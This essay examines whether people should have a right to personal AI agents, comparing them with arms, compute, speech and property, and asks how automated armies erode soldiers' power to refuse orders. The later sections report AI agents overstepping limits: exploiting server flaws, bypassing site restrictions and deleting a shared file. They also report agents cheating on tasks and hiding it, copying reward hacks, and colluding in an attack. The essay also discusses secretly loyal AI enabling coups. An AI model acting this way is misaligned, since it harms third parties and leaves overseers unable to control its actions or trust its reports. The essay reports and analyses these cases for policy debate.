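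The Second Amendment may well come to protect armed robots, but it almost certainly will not protect an ordinary personal agent unless the Supreme Court greatly expands its definition of a weapon.

### The duties that come with a militia

The militia reading of the Second Amendment suits the political aim of these proposals better than *Heller* does. Advocates of personal agents mostly want a balance of power, as republican writers did when they defended citizen militias. *Heller* centres on self-defence at home, which is a much narrower purpose.

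But a militia right would come with duties. The Constitution lets Congress organise, arm and discipline the militia, and leaves its training to the states. Under the Militia Act of 1792, men had to enrol and bring their muskets for inspection. An AI equivalent might require owners to register their agents, install approved software, attend training and lend their agents to the government during a cyberattack. Anyone outside the militia might have no right to an agent. An agent that officials can inspect and call into service would also be a weak check on those officials.

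The individual-right reading of the Second Amendment avoids most of these duties, but not necessarily registration. In *Heller*, the Court ordered Washington, D.C., to let Dick Heller register his handgun and did not hold that registration itself was unconstitutional.

### An investor's case and a gun-rights case

Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the broadest claim in *The Right to Bear Technology* (2025). She argues that the Second Amendment is the only amendment that gives Americans a right to a specific technology, and that the framers named arms because they enforce all the other rights. She believes this left Americans with the conviction that they may use technology for expression, leverage and, if necessary, force. She concedes that the Constitution does not contain this wider right, and she does not mention AI. As a technology investor,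 she stands to gain if governments restrict technology companies less.

Boyle cites Chris Miller's *Chip War*, which says that the Department of Defense bought 72 per cent of all integrated circuits in 1965. This is evidence that the government's demand for weapons helped to build Silicon Valley, but not that citizens' right to own weapons did. Boyle also wants technology companies to serve the national interest, so her essay argues for a well-armed state at least as much as for well-armed citizens. The First Amendment also protects "the press", which in 1791 meant the printing press as well as the printing trade.

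Open Source Defense applies the Second Amendment directly to AI and wants rights to create, sell, buy and possess it. Its newsletter criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting the government control their models when they could have gone to court. The newsletter appeared just after Anthropic's Fable model returned to open access after a 20-day absence.

A constitutional right would let those companies sue, but they might not. Their users might try instead, though that could be difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users alleged that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court rejected their claim because they had not shown that the officials were likely to harm them in the future.

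### What right-to-compute laws protect

Montana passed the first general right-to-compute law in April 2025. According to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, the law built on the state's 2023 "right to mine" law for digital currencies and came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank. The bill's sponsor, state senator Daniel Zolnikov, sits on the institute's board.

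Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), state and local governments may restrict private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest. This standard resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American judges apply, which governments usually fail. The Act defines computational resources as almost anything that processes information, including hardware, algorithms and machine learning, so the definition should cover an open-weight model on a home computer.

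The legislature named four interests that count as compelling, without ruling out others:

- requiring risk policies where AI controls critical infrastructure
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances from data centres

The Act requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, but only after the system is in use. An earlier draft also required a way to shut the system down, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The Act does not change intellectual property law or federal law.

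The protection covers only "lawful purposes", so legislators could arguably avoid the test by making a particular use of AI illegal. They could also repeal the Act by an ordinary vote. In that respect the Act is closer to the English clause of 1689, which left Parliament free to change the law, than to the Second Amendment.

Supporters of these laws often talk about individuals. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, give the example of a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server. But in Montana the disputes have been about data centres. A company proposed one on 5,000 acres at Broadview in August 2025, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require approval from two-thirds of the county's voters. *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) reports that county officials did not know whether the Act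 let them regulate the project.

In October 2026 Missoula's city council adopted an ordinance to stop data centres from expanding within the city. City staff said its broader definition of a data centre closed a "loophole" (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). A local company, CubCloud AI, sued on 4 November, arguing that the ordinance serves no compelling interest and is not narrowly tailored (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The case could give judges an early chance to decide how strict the Act is.

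The Act does not distinguish between a family's server and a large company's data centre. It could therefore help big companies accumulate more compute, although many advocates of personal agents want to prevent one company from dominating everyone else.

Arizona's HB 2342, also signed in 2025, is much narrower but closer to the idea of a personal agent. MultiState explains that the law stops local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home, and that its supporters were thinking mainly of cryptocurrency miners.

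Other states have been slower to act, even though the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, offers a *Right to Compute Act* with much the same test as Montana's. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment and then passed a bill, HB 1124, in March 2026. The Senate sent the bill for further study on 14 May, according to the General Court's docket, *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* page lists Ohio's bill as still in a House committee. Barkley and Chinault list South Carolina's bill as introduced, and Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that Idaho's never got out of committee.

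None of these states could protect an agent from a valid federal ban, because federal law overrides state law. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. For three years, it would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Montana's Act probably would not conflict with the bill's limit on state laws, since the Act restricts governments and places few duties on developers. But the Act could not exempt a company in Montana from the federal requirements.

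### From encryption to AI as speech

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it generally required a licence. Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program, PGP, spread abroad, but dropped the case in 1996. Although the software was classed as a munition, the main court challenges to the export rules relied on the First Amendment rather than the Second.

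Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

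The engineer Phil Karn had less success. The State Department let him export a book by Bruce Schneier that contained encryption code, but not a disk with the same code, and a judge upheld that decision in 1996. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for copying DVDs, an appeals court accepted that code is speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does.

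These cases probably protect people who publish AI software more than people who want an agent to act for them. Even publishers may not be fully covered. The reasoning in *Junger* may not extend to a model's trained parameters, which are billions of numbers that programmers do not read to learn each other's ideas.

A reader commenting on the Open Source Defense newsletter argued that encryption won mainly because nobody could stop it, rather than because of any legal argument. The history partly supports this, since no final court ruling forced the government to change its rules. But software companies also lobbied for the change, and the lawsuits added to the pressure.

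Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, bases his argument on the rights of readers rather than programmers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. Barthold infers that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, including a machine. He adds that the government cannot avoid this right by restricting AI companies instead of their users, because that would still burden the users, just as restricting a bookseller burdens its customers.

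He also argues that AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and limit what a model will say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court explained that social media companies exercise this kind of editorial judgment when they arrange their feeds, and that the First Amendment protects it.

In 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, doubted that AI output is speech. She refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character.ai by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself after talking to one of its chatbots. She was not convinced that the chatbot's words reflected a human's expressive choice. The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Barthold replies that the First Amendment unquestionably protects Jackson Pollock's paintings, even though Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land.

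Barthold's argument is fairly strong for a chatbot that answers questions, but weaker for an agent that moves money or breaks into a computer, because governments have much more freedom to regulate actions than speech. He accepts that states may regulate a chatbot's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use.

### Whether personalising an agent makes it property

*Locke, Meet Claude* (Frazier, 2026) draws on the philosopher John Locke's argument that people come to own natural things by mixing their labour with them. Frazier thinks users do something similar when they adapt an agent to their values and goals and give it access to their files. In his view, the more personal the agent becomes, the stronger the government's reasons for interfering should have to be. He presents this as a starting point and invites other lawyers to develop it.

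Locke, however, was writing about things that nobody owned yet. A Meta customer who spends years personalising an agent is working on something that already belongs to Meta, like a tenant improving a landlord's garden. The customer may own the notes and instructions, but what happens to the rest depends on the contract. Someone who personalises an open-weight model has a better claim, at least to that copy.

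Owning a model would not guarantee the right to keep it or to use it freely. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it follows a fair process and pays just compensation. Governments can also often restrict how people use their property without paying them.

Frazier is more interested in wide access than most of the other advocates. Locke thought nobody should take more than they could use before it spoiled, and Frazier suggests governments may have a similar reason to stop a few companies from hoarding data or compute. Compute does not spoil, and he admits large companies would probably use all they had, so he asks whether enough would remain for researchers and others.

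Frazier also discusses the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the government use its models for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California blocked that designation, and he takes her ruling as support for a liberty to offer AI services, but in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The dispute was between a supplier and the government, and neither claimed a right for Anthropic's users.

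### Monitoring and private suppliers

The table shows what each kind of right would probably protect. Most of these questions have not reached the courts, so the answers are predictions.

| Legal basis | Owning an agent | Using it | Access to a company's model | Freedom from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to arms | Only if it counts as a weapon | Mainly for self-defence | No | No |
| Right-to-compute law | Yes, against state and local government | Yes, for lawful purposes | Only against state and local restrictions | Not directly |
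| Free speech | Perhaps, if its code or parameters are speech | Yes for information, less for actions | Only against government restrictions | Limited |
| Property | Yes, for a copy the user owns | Yes, within the law | Only as the contract allows | Limited |

Monitoring could matter as much as ownership, because an agent that manages someone's health, career and money would hold a great deal of information about them. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, is more useful against monitoring than the Second. Police generally need a warrant to search a computer in someone's home, but in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose much of this protection for information they give to a bank or telephone company. It narrowed that rule in 2018 for mobile phone location records. An agent that runs at home therefore has clearer protection than one on a company's servers. New Hampshire's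 bill might have given users there a stronger claim, because it cited the state's constitutional right to privacy as well as property and free expression.

All these constitutional rights restrain governments and generally leave private companies free to refuse a customer. A gun shop can decline to sell someone a pistol without violating the Second Amendment. Likewise, an AI company could close a user's account, raise its prices or make its agent less obedient without violating any of these rights. Montana's Act also applies only to "government actions".

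Legislators can impose duties on private companies through ordinary laws. A 2008 Florida law, for example, stops many employers from banning guns in employees' locked cars. A similar law for AI might require companies to serve all adults, give notice before changing an agent, or let users move their data to a competitor.

But the free-speech argument could work against such a law. If choosing how a model behaves is editorial judgment, a company might claim a constitutional right to decide what its agent will refuse to say, even to the person it is supposed to represent. Barthold firmly rejects any state-given right to have one's views included in AI training data or outputs. Courts might still uphold a simple duty to serve every customer, but a duty to make the agent say whatever its user wants would be much harder to defend.

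## What automated armies would do to the soldier's power to refuse

A legal right to an AI agent would be worth little under a government that ignored the courts. But a ruler who wants to ignore the courts needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out his orders, and they can refuse. This check on power works even where ordinary citizens own no weapons.

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume wondered why the many submit so easily to the few. He reasoned that the governed are always stronger, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he mainly meant people's belief that a government serves their interests or has a right to rule. A sultan of Egypt could drive his subjects like animals, but he had to persuade the mamluks, the soldiers he used to do it. Hume thought even fear of a tyrant depended on opinion, because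 "as a single man, his bodily force can reach but a small way".

Soldiers' power to refuse can be a narrow check on a ruler. Egypt's sultans needed the loyalty of their mamluk soldiers but not of the peasants. Refusal protects ordinary people best when the soldiers come from among them, as the Pittsburgh militiamen did in 1877.

### Petrograd and Beijing

In March 1917 crowds filled the centre of Petrograd, then the Russian capital, to protest against bread shortages and the war. Tsar Nicholas II ordered the garrison to end the disorder. On 11 March a training detachment of the Volynsky regiment fired into a crowd, killing dozens. The next morning the same men refused to go out, and their commander was shot dead as he left them. The men went to neighbouring barracks to win over other regiments, and by evening tens of thousands of soldiers had joined the revolt. The tsar abdicated on 15 March,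 after his generals advised him to.

The mutiny succeeded partly because Nicholas had no reliable troops close enough to replace the garrison. Refusal does not stop a ruler who still has enough people willing to obey, as China's leaders did in 1989. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing, his superiors removed him, and a court-martial sent him to prison. His army went in under other officers, and the troops who cleared the city killed at least several hundred people.

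### The argument that AI removes the check

In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) argues that a ruler may soon need hardly any soldiers. Ball wrote the post for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which studies how free societies should adapt to AI, but the post gives only his own views. He starts from the claim that political and military power has always depended on labour, because rulers needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state, and taxpayers to fund it. The history of armies largely supports this claim, although rulers could often manage with the cooperation of a small group, such as Prussia's nobles.

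Ball then suggests that machines could take over all of this work. Autonomous weapons would replace soldiers and police, AI would run much of the bureaucracy, and the state could draw its revenue from data centres instead of wages. People might still vote but have little power. Ball quotes Hume's remark as if it were about popular opinion, but Hume also meant the opinion of a despot's guards. Autonomous weapons would change this part most directly, because a ruler would not have to persuade them to obey.

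Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the same danger in more detail. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. These capabilities were well beyond any existing system in April 2025, but the report noted that many researchers thought them plausible within five or ten years.

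Even if such machines exist, governments have to choose to use them. Forethought expects competition between armies to push governments into it, perhaps hastily in a crisis. This seems likely, since a government that kept its human soldiers on principle might lose a war to one that had replaced them.

It is less certain that the machines would obey one person. Forethought describes three ways in which a small group could gain control:

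- AI systems in the army or government could be openly loyal to a leader.
- They could be secretly loyal to someone else, most likely a senior figure at the company that built them.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable AI.

According to the report, military AI is unlikely to be openly loyal to a leader by default, because there would be pressure to make it obey the law. But a head of state is often the army's lawful commander, and so would have a respectable reason to demand the AI's obedience. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that governments may not want AI that comes with conditions on its use.

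Automation could change every term in the inequality for political concessions, C < p × L. Machines that do people's work reduce L, the ruler's loss if people refuse. Surveillance may reduce p, the chance that they refuse. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out that AI can analyse camera footage and messages, work that once required large numbers of police and informants. C, the cost of conceding, may rise because people who have no work and live on state benefits have more reason to vote for taking wealth from the owners of the machines.

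Suppose C is 20, p is 50 per cent and L is 100. The ruler expects to lose 50 by refusing and 20 by conceding, so he concedes. If L falls to 30 and C rises to 25, with p unchanged, he expects to lose 15 by refusing and 25 by conceding, so he can refuse.

Even partial automation could have this effect. Imagine an army of 10,000 in which only one soldier in ten would fire on a peaceful crowd. A ruler who needs the whole army cannot rely on it. If machines allow 1,000 people to do the same work, he only needs to find the 1,000 who would fire.

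Britain and the United States, however, both ended conscription without taking away anyone's vote, so rights can outlast the dependence that helped to win them. But both governments still relied on volunteer soldiers who could disobey, and on millions of workers and taxpayers, so the end of conscription tested only a small part of the argument.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on why democracies arose and survived, and concluded that the automation of ordinary work and rising inequality threaten them most, with military automation as a contributing factor. He also cites research that found little correlation between democracy and a heavily armed citizenry, which suggests that citizens' own guns would be a poor substitute for soldiers who can refuse orders.

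### How far armies have automated

Ukraine is probably the best test of robots in a ground war. Its ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Russian attack drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so most of the robots carry supplies. Others evacuate the wounded, lay mines or attack. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion to run them.

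Robots have had less success at replacing soldiers in an assault. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an attack that Russian drones defeated. Russia's robots are vulnerable too. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026 and forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. That figure is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff counted only 3,213 since 2022, according to *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026).

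The United States is reorganising its forces around drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for them to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, named the project after Agincourt and compared cheap drones to the longbow. But to use the longbow, English kings had to let thousands of their subjects become skilled archers, whereas mass-produced drones could let a government rely on fewer people.

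Critics of the argument about automated armies object that drones have so far fought alongside infantry without making infantry less important. The failed robot assault and the return of Russian troops to supply work support this objection. But in February, Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines were increasingly holding Ukraine's front line, and the number of robot missions has since multiplied.

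The objection also concerns battles between armies, but a soldier's refusal matters most when a ruler turns force on his own people. A robot that cannot survive Russian drones might still clear a square of unarmed protesters. Progress on the battlefield may therefore be a poor guide to how soon a ruler could do without soldiers at home.

Autonomous forces would still need mechanics, suppliers and organisers, and these people could refuse too. They might have considerable leverage. The Afghan air force, for example, could not keep flying without its foreign contractors. But there would be fewer of them than there had been soldiers, and a ruler could choose them for their loyalty. They would also be further from the violence, and might never receive an order as plain as an order to fire on a crowd.

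### Whether a ruler would still need consent

Another objection is that winning battles is not enough to govern. An occupier also needs people to accept his authority, because a hostile population can sabotage his mines, roads and power lines, and robots are no better than riflemen at winning people over. The history of insurgencies provides some support for this objection.

But armies have failed against insurgents partly because they could not identify them, and AI surveillance might solve much of that problem. The objection also depends on the ruler wanting a working society. If machines produced his wealth, he might need to guard only the mines, factories and data centres. Its proponents usually accept that he could also hold territory by killing or expelling the inhabitants, which the history of colonial frontiers shows is a serious exception.

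Some critics doubt that such a regime would last. Dictators punish people who bring bad news, so they come to believe flattery. They drive away talented people, they have to delegate power to subordinates who may betray them, and they eventually die. AI might ease some of these problems. Forethought suggests that a ruler could replace even his closest allies with loyal machines and stay in power indefinitely. Succession looks harder to automate, because a system loyal to one man would need instructions about whom to obey after his death, and his possible heirs would have good reason to fight over those instructions.

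These weaknesses may not bring down a regime soon enough to help the people living under it. The Tokugawa shoguns faced most of these weaknesses and still ruled for more than 250 years, and regimes that lasted only a decade or two have killed millions.

### Machines that could refuse

If machines replace soldiers, engineers could try to build the power to refuse into the machines. American soldiers have a legal duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and *Law-Following AI* proposes a similar duty for AI agents. The paper contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever doing so helped the person they served, without the fear of prison that may restrain a human henchman.

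*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that Congress should pay for AI agents in the government's most coercive work, such as surveillance and law enforcement, only if the government can show that the agents obey the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan admit that nobody yet knows how to be sure of this. An agent might behave well in tests and differently in use, or a secret phrase might cause it to break the law. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) still call law-following AI only "plausibly desirable".

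Obedience to the law would also be a different check from the one that worked in Petrograd, where the Volynsky soldiers mutinied. A machine that strictly followed Russian law would probably have gone on firing. Elected leaders who become dictators also often change the law. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how they fill courts and legislatures with their supporters, and gives Venezuela as an example. A law-following army might resist such a leader's early illegal steps but obey him once he had rewritten the law.

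Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks for something closer to a soldier's conscience. It tells Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power fairly and openly, and whether elections and courts can still restrain them, rather than rely on existing law alone. This would deal better with a leader who rewrites the law, but it requires people to trust a machine's political judgment. It also depends on the developer, who can train the model differently.

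Refusal alone may not be enough to stop a coup. Davidson explains that a small part of an army can carry out a coup if the rest stands aside, because soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and tend to join whichever side seems to have won. He thinks a plotter would win if a tenth of an automated army secretly obeyed him and the rest did nothing.

This creates a problem for Forethought's recommendation that armies should buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose an army has ten robot divisions, and any one model has a 70 per cent chance of obeying an illegal order. If all ten divisions run the same model, a plotter has a 70 per cent chance of commanding the whole army. If each runs a different model and the models' responses are independent, his chance of commanding all ten is less than 3 per cent. But if he needs only one division, having ten different models makes it almost certain that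 he will find one that obeys.

Separate suppliers of military AI help much more against a coup if the other divisions would defend the government, but few people would want machines to start fighting on their own judgment. Forethought also recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. This is probably the safer rule, because it leaves the decision to resist with several human commanders.

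Governments could also keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most. *Law-Following AI* considers a ban on government use of AI agents but doubts that it would be wise, partly because foreign rivals would use them anyway. That reason is much weaker for police work, since no country needs to control its own crowds with armed robots to keep up with a foreign army. A ban limited to domestic policing would not stop a ruler from turning the army's robots on his people, but he would have to break a clear rule to do it.

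### What personal agents could add

Forethought argues that if everyone had the most powerful AI, a small group would find it hard to take over, because others could keep it in check. But it expects the most dangerous capabilities to be kept from the public for safety reasons, and it recommends sharing them among several independent institutions. Ball also doubts that the most radical decentralisation is the answer. He wants individuals to have broad control over the AI they use, but not a world in which anyone can easily harm thousands of people.

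Personal agents would also work differently from a soldier's refusal. A soldier who refuses takes away something the ruler needs, while a citizen's agent adds something that the ruler may be able to outmatch. Let F be the force a ruler has on paper, r the share of it that refuses, and A the power that citizens can set against him. He prevails when

F × (1 − r) > A

Suppose the ruler's forces have 100 units of power and the citizens have 10. If the forces are human soldiers, the ruler loses when more than 90 per cent of them refuse to fight, as most of the Petrograd garrison eventually did. If they are obedient machines, none refuse, so the citizens would need ten times as much power to stop him, and he could then build more machines. Zuckerberg's plan would make this gap permanent, since he wants the police and the military always to have more AI than the public.

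Personal AI agents could still strengthen soldiers' power to refuse while armies consist mostly of people. Coup plotters often seize radio stations and announce that they have already won, so that soldiers who dislike the coup think they are alone. Agents that collected and checked reports from around the country could show those soldiers how many others were refusing. But plotters with better AI could flood the same channels with false reports, and even accurate reports would no longer help once machines had replaced the soldiers who might refuse.

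Agents would give citizens leverage like a soldier's only if the ruler depended on the agents' work. If agents earned much of the country's taxable income, for example, their owners could threaten to cut tax revenue by stopping them all at once, as railway workers can threaten to stop the trains. The threat would fail if the company running the agents could restart them without their owners' consent.

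## How a personal AI agent differs from a personal weapon

The company that makes an AI agent could restart it after its owner has shut it down, which no gunmaker can do with a rifle. Unlike a rifle, an agent can also misunderstand an order, run as a thousand copies or write to a landlord. The argument from armed citizens depends on AI agents resembling weapons in the respects that mattered, so each difference weakens or strengthens the case for giving everyone an agent.

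### Agents that depart from their instructions

A gun can misfire or hit the wrong person, but it has no goals. An AI agent has to interpret what its user wants, choose the steps and judge when to stop. It may misread an instruction or carry it out too aggressively. It may also act on a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, which Anthropic calls agentic misalignment.

Excessive persistence explains most of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During ordinary jobs such as web searches and data collection, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and thought that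 clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cases. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. But a personal agent would be of little use without the web, and most people give vague instructions every day.

In a test of hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). However, few people will ask their agents to break into networks.

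Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of its models' work for serious break-ins and found four, all of which it already knew about (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The search flagged only 9.2 million of those records for possible signs of internet access, so dividing four by 481 million would understate the risk.

Cheating is much more common. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. At those rates, an agent doing ten such tasks a day would cheat about 29 times a year if it ran on Astra and 292 times if it ran on Neon. The everyday rate is probably lower, because many tasks offer no easy way to cheat.

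An agent may harm someone other than its principal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

Telling an agent not to cheat helps only partly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models hacking challenges with and without such instructions. The strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and instructions made four models cheat more.

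Zuckerberg argues in Meta's essay that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising agents, the industry will have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals. This follows only if users notice when their agents fail them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most did not disclose it when asked. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company.

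Zuckerberg also expects agents with different owners to check one another. This works best if the agents fail independently, as rifles mostly do, but they may not. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had passed, 94 per cent of agents cheated too, and 34 per cent did so even after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

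Personal AI agents might cooperate in ways that the people they work for never approved. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal agents were communicating and collaborating before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Agents working for different people would not normally share so much of their work, but they would exchange messages, and many would run on the same model. Platformer criticises Zuckerberg for treating safety as a question of who holds power, when it also depends on whether anyone can control the systems. The criticism is fair, and unreliable agents weaken the case for giving everyone one.

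### Who can take an agent away

A gunmaker has no power over a gun after selling it. Rulers who wanted to disarm a population had to go from house to house, and households that refused together were fairly safe. Refusing together does not protect users of a hosted agent, which runs on a company's computers, because a government can cut them all off with a single order to the company. When Anthropic's Fable model disappeared from open access in 2026, its users could do little about it.

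The company can also change an agent without taking it away. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of hosted models may have little control over updates, and Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* objects that "access is not power." A user might never discover that an update had made the agent slightly less willing to recommend a competitor or help with a complaint.

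An open-weight model is much closer to a hidden musket, because its maker cannot alter it remotely. It is better than a musket in one respect, because people can copy it almost for free, and a government that seized one computer would not get the other copies.

Owners of an open-weight model need hardware and the skill to run it, which Sharp and colleagues think favours people who already have money and expertise. The agent also depends on banks, software platforms and cloud companies, any of which could refuse it access. Muskets also depended on outside suppliers, and the American rebels had to import most of their gunpowder.

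People who want an agent that nobody can cut off may have to accept a less reliable one. In Gray Swan's tests, open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated the most, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Openness may not be the cause, because two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did even worse, at 50.9 and 62.8 per cent.

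The comparison with guns makes the proposal look much better than it is if the agents are hosted. It is roughly fair for open-weight agents, though what makes them hard to confiscate also makes their misuse hard to stop.

### More compute buys more agents

A person can fire only one gun at a time, so a lord with a thousand muskets needed a thousand men, any of whom could refuse an order. A company with enough compute can run a thousand agents without anyone's consent. Sharp and colleagues compare this to directing a workforce rather than owning a better tool.

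One paper divides inequality in agents into three parts: whether a person can get an agent, how good it is, and how many that person can run. Zuckerberg's free version addresses access, but his plan to auction additional compute would tend to widen differences in quality and number. He says the auction would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct compute to whatever people collectively value most. But an auction measures value by what people will pay, and the rich can pay more.

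Suppose everyone pays the same price for compute. Then 100,000 tenants who each spend $20 a month have as much compute between them as a property company that spends $2 million a month. But the company can use all of its compute against one tenant at a time, much as a ruler could disarm one district at a time.

How much an advantage in compute matters depends on the task. An agent that claims a tax refund only needs to fill in the form correctly, and extra compute adds nothing. Sharp and colleagues expect a cheap tier to be adequate for many everyday uses. They also cite research showing that more agents can improve results on difficult problems, but that the gains may shrink quickly when the agents are very similar. Extra compute is likely to help most in contests such as negotiations and lawsuits, where the outcome depends on how each side compares with the other. Even there, a weak agent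 might improve the position of a tenant who now has no lawyer, though the gap between tenant and landlord could stay large.

Compute could also become cheap enough for these differences to matter less, as happened with computers. *All Watched Over*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, describes how Californian hobbyists in the 1970s wanted small, cheap machines to replace the mainframes of companies like IBM, and helped to start the personal computer industry. The essay argues that AI is moving the other way, into larger data centres, because more computing power makes a model more intelligent. It concludes that people will have to build distribution into AI deliberately, though not that central control is inevitable. Muskets spread without anyone planning it, and a king's musket was no better than a peasant's. Agents seem likely to be less equal than muskets were, which counts against the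 proposal.

### Agents that can organise people

Militias and rebels often failed because they could not coordinate. An agent can make it cheaper for each person to contribute to a common effort, which a gun cannot. Adam Smith's weaver skipped drill because it cost him far more than his share of the benefit, which was only half a shilling. If an agent could do the equivalent work for a quarter of a shilling, he would gain by contributing even if he cared only about himself. Agents could make it this cheap to read a planning application or check a council's accounts.

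Agents could also help people who are willing to act only if others do. In the earlier example of households deciding whether to hand in their weapons, defiance became safe once 500 of them refused. Agents could privately ask each household whether it would refuse if 499 others did, and announce the result only after 500 had agreed, so no household would have to go first. The same method would suit a rent strike or a boycott.

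Small legal claims are another example. A tenant will not spend $2,000 on a lawyer to recover a $200 deposit, but might spend $5 on an agent. A landlord who could once keep a thousand deposits without being sued might then face a claim for each one. Sharp and colleagues likewise suggest that agents could reduce the cost of bargaining, help run campaigns and look for benefits people are owed.

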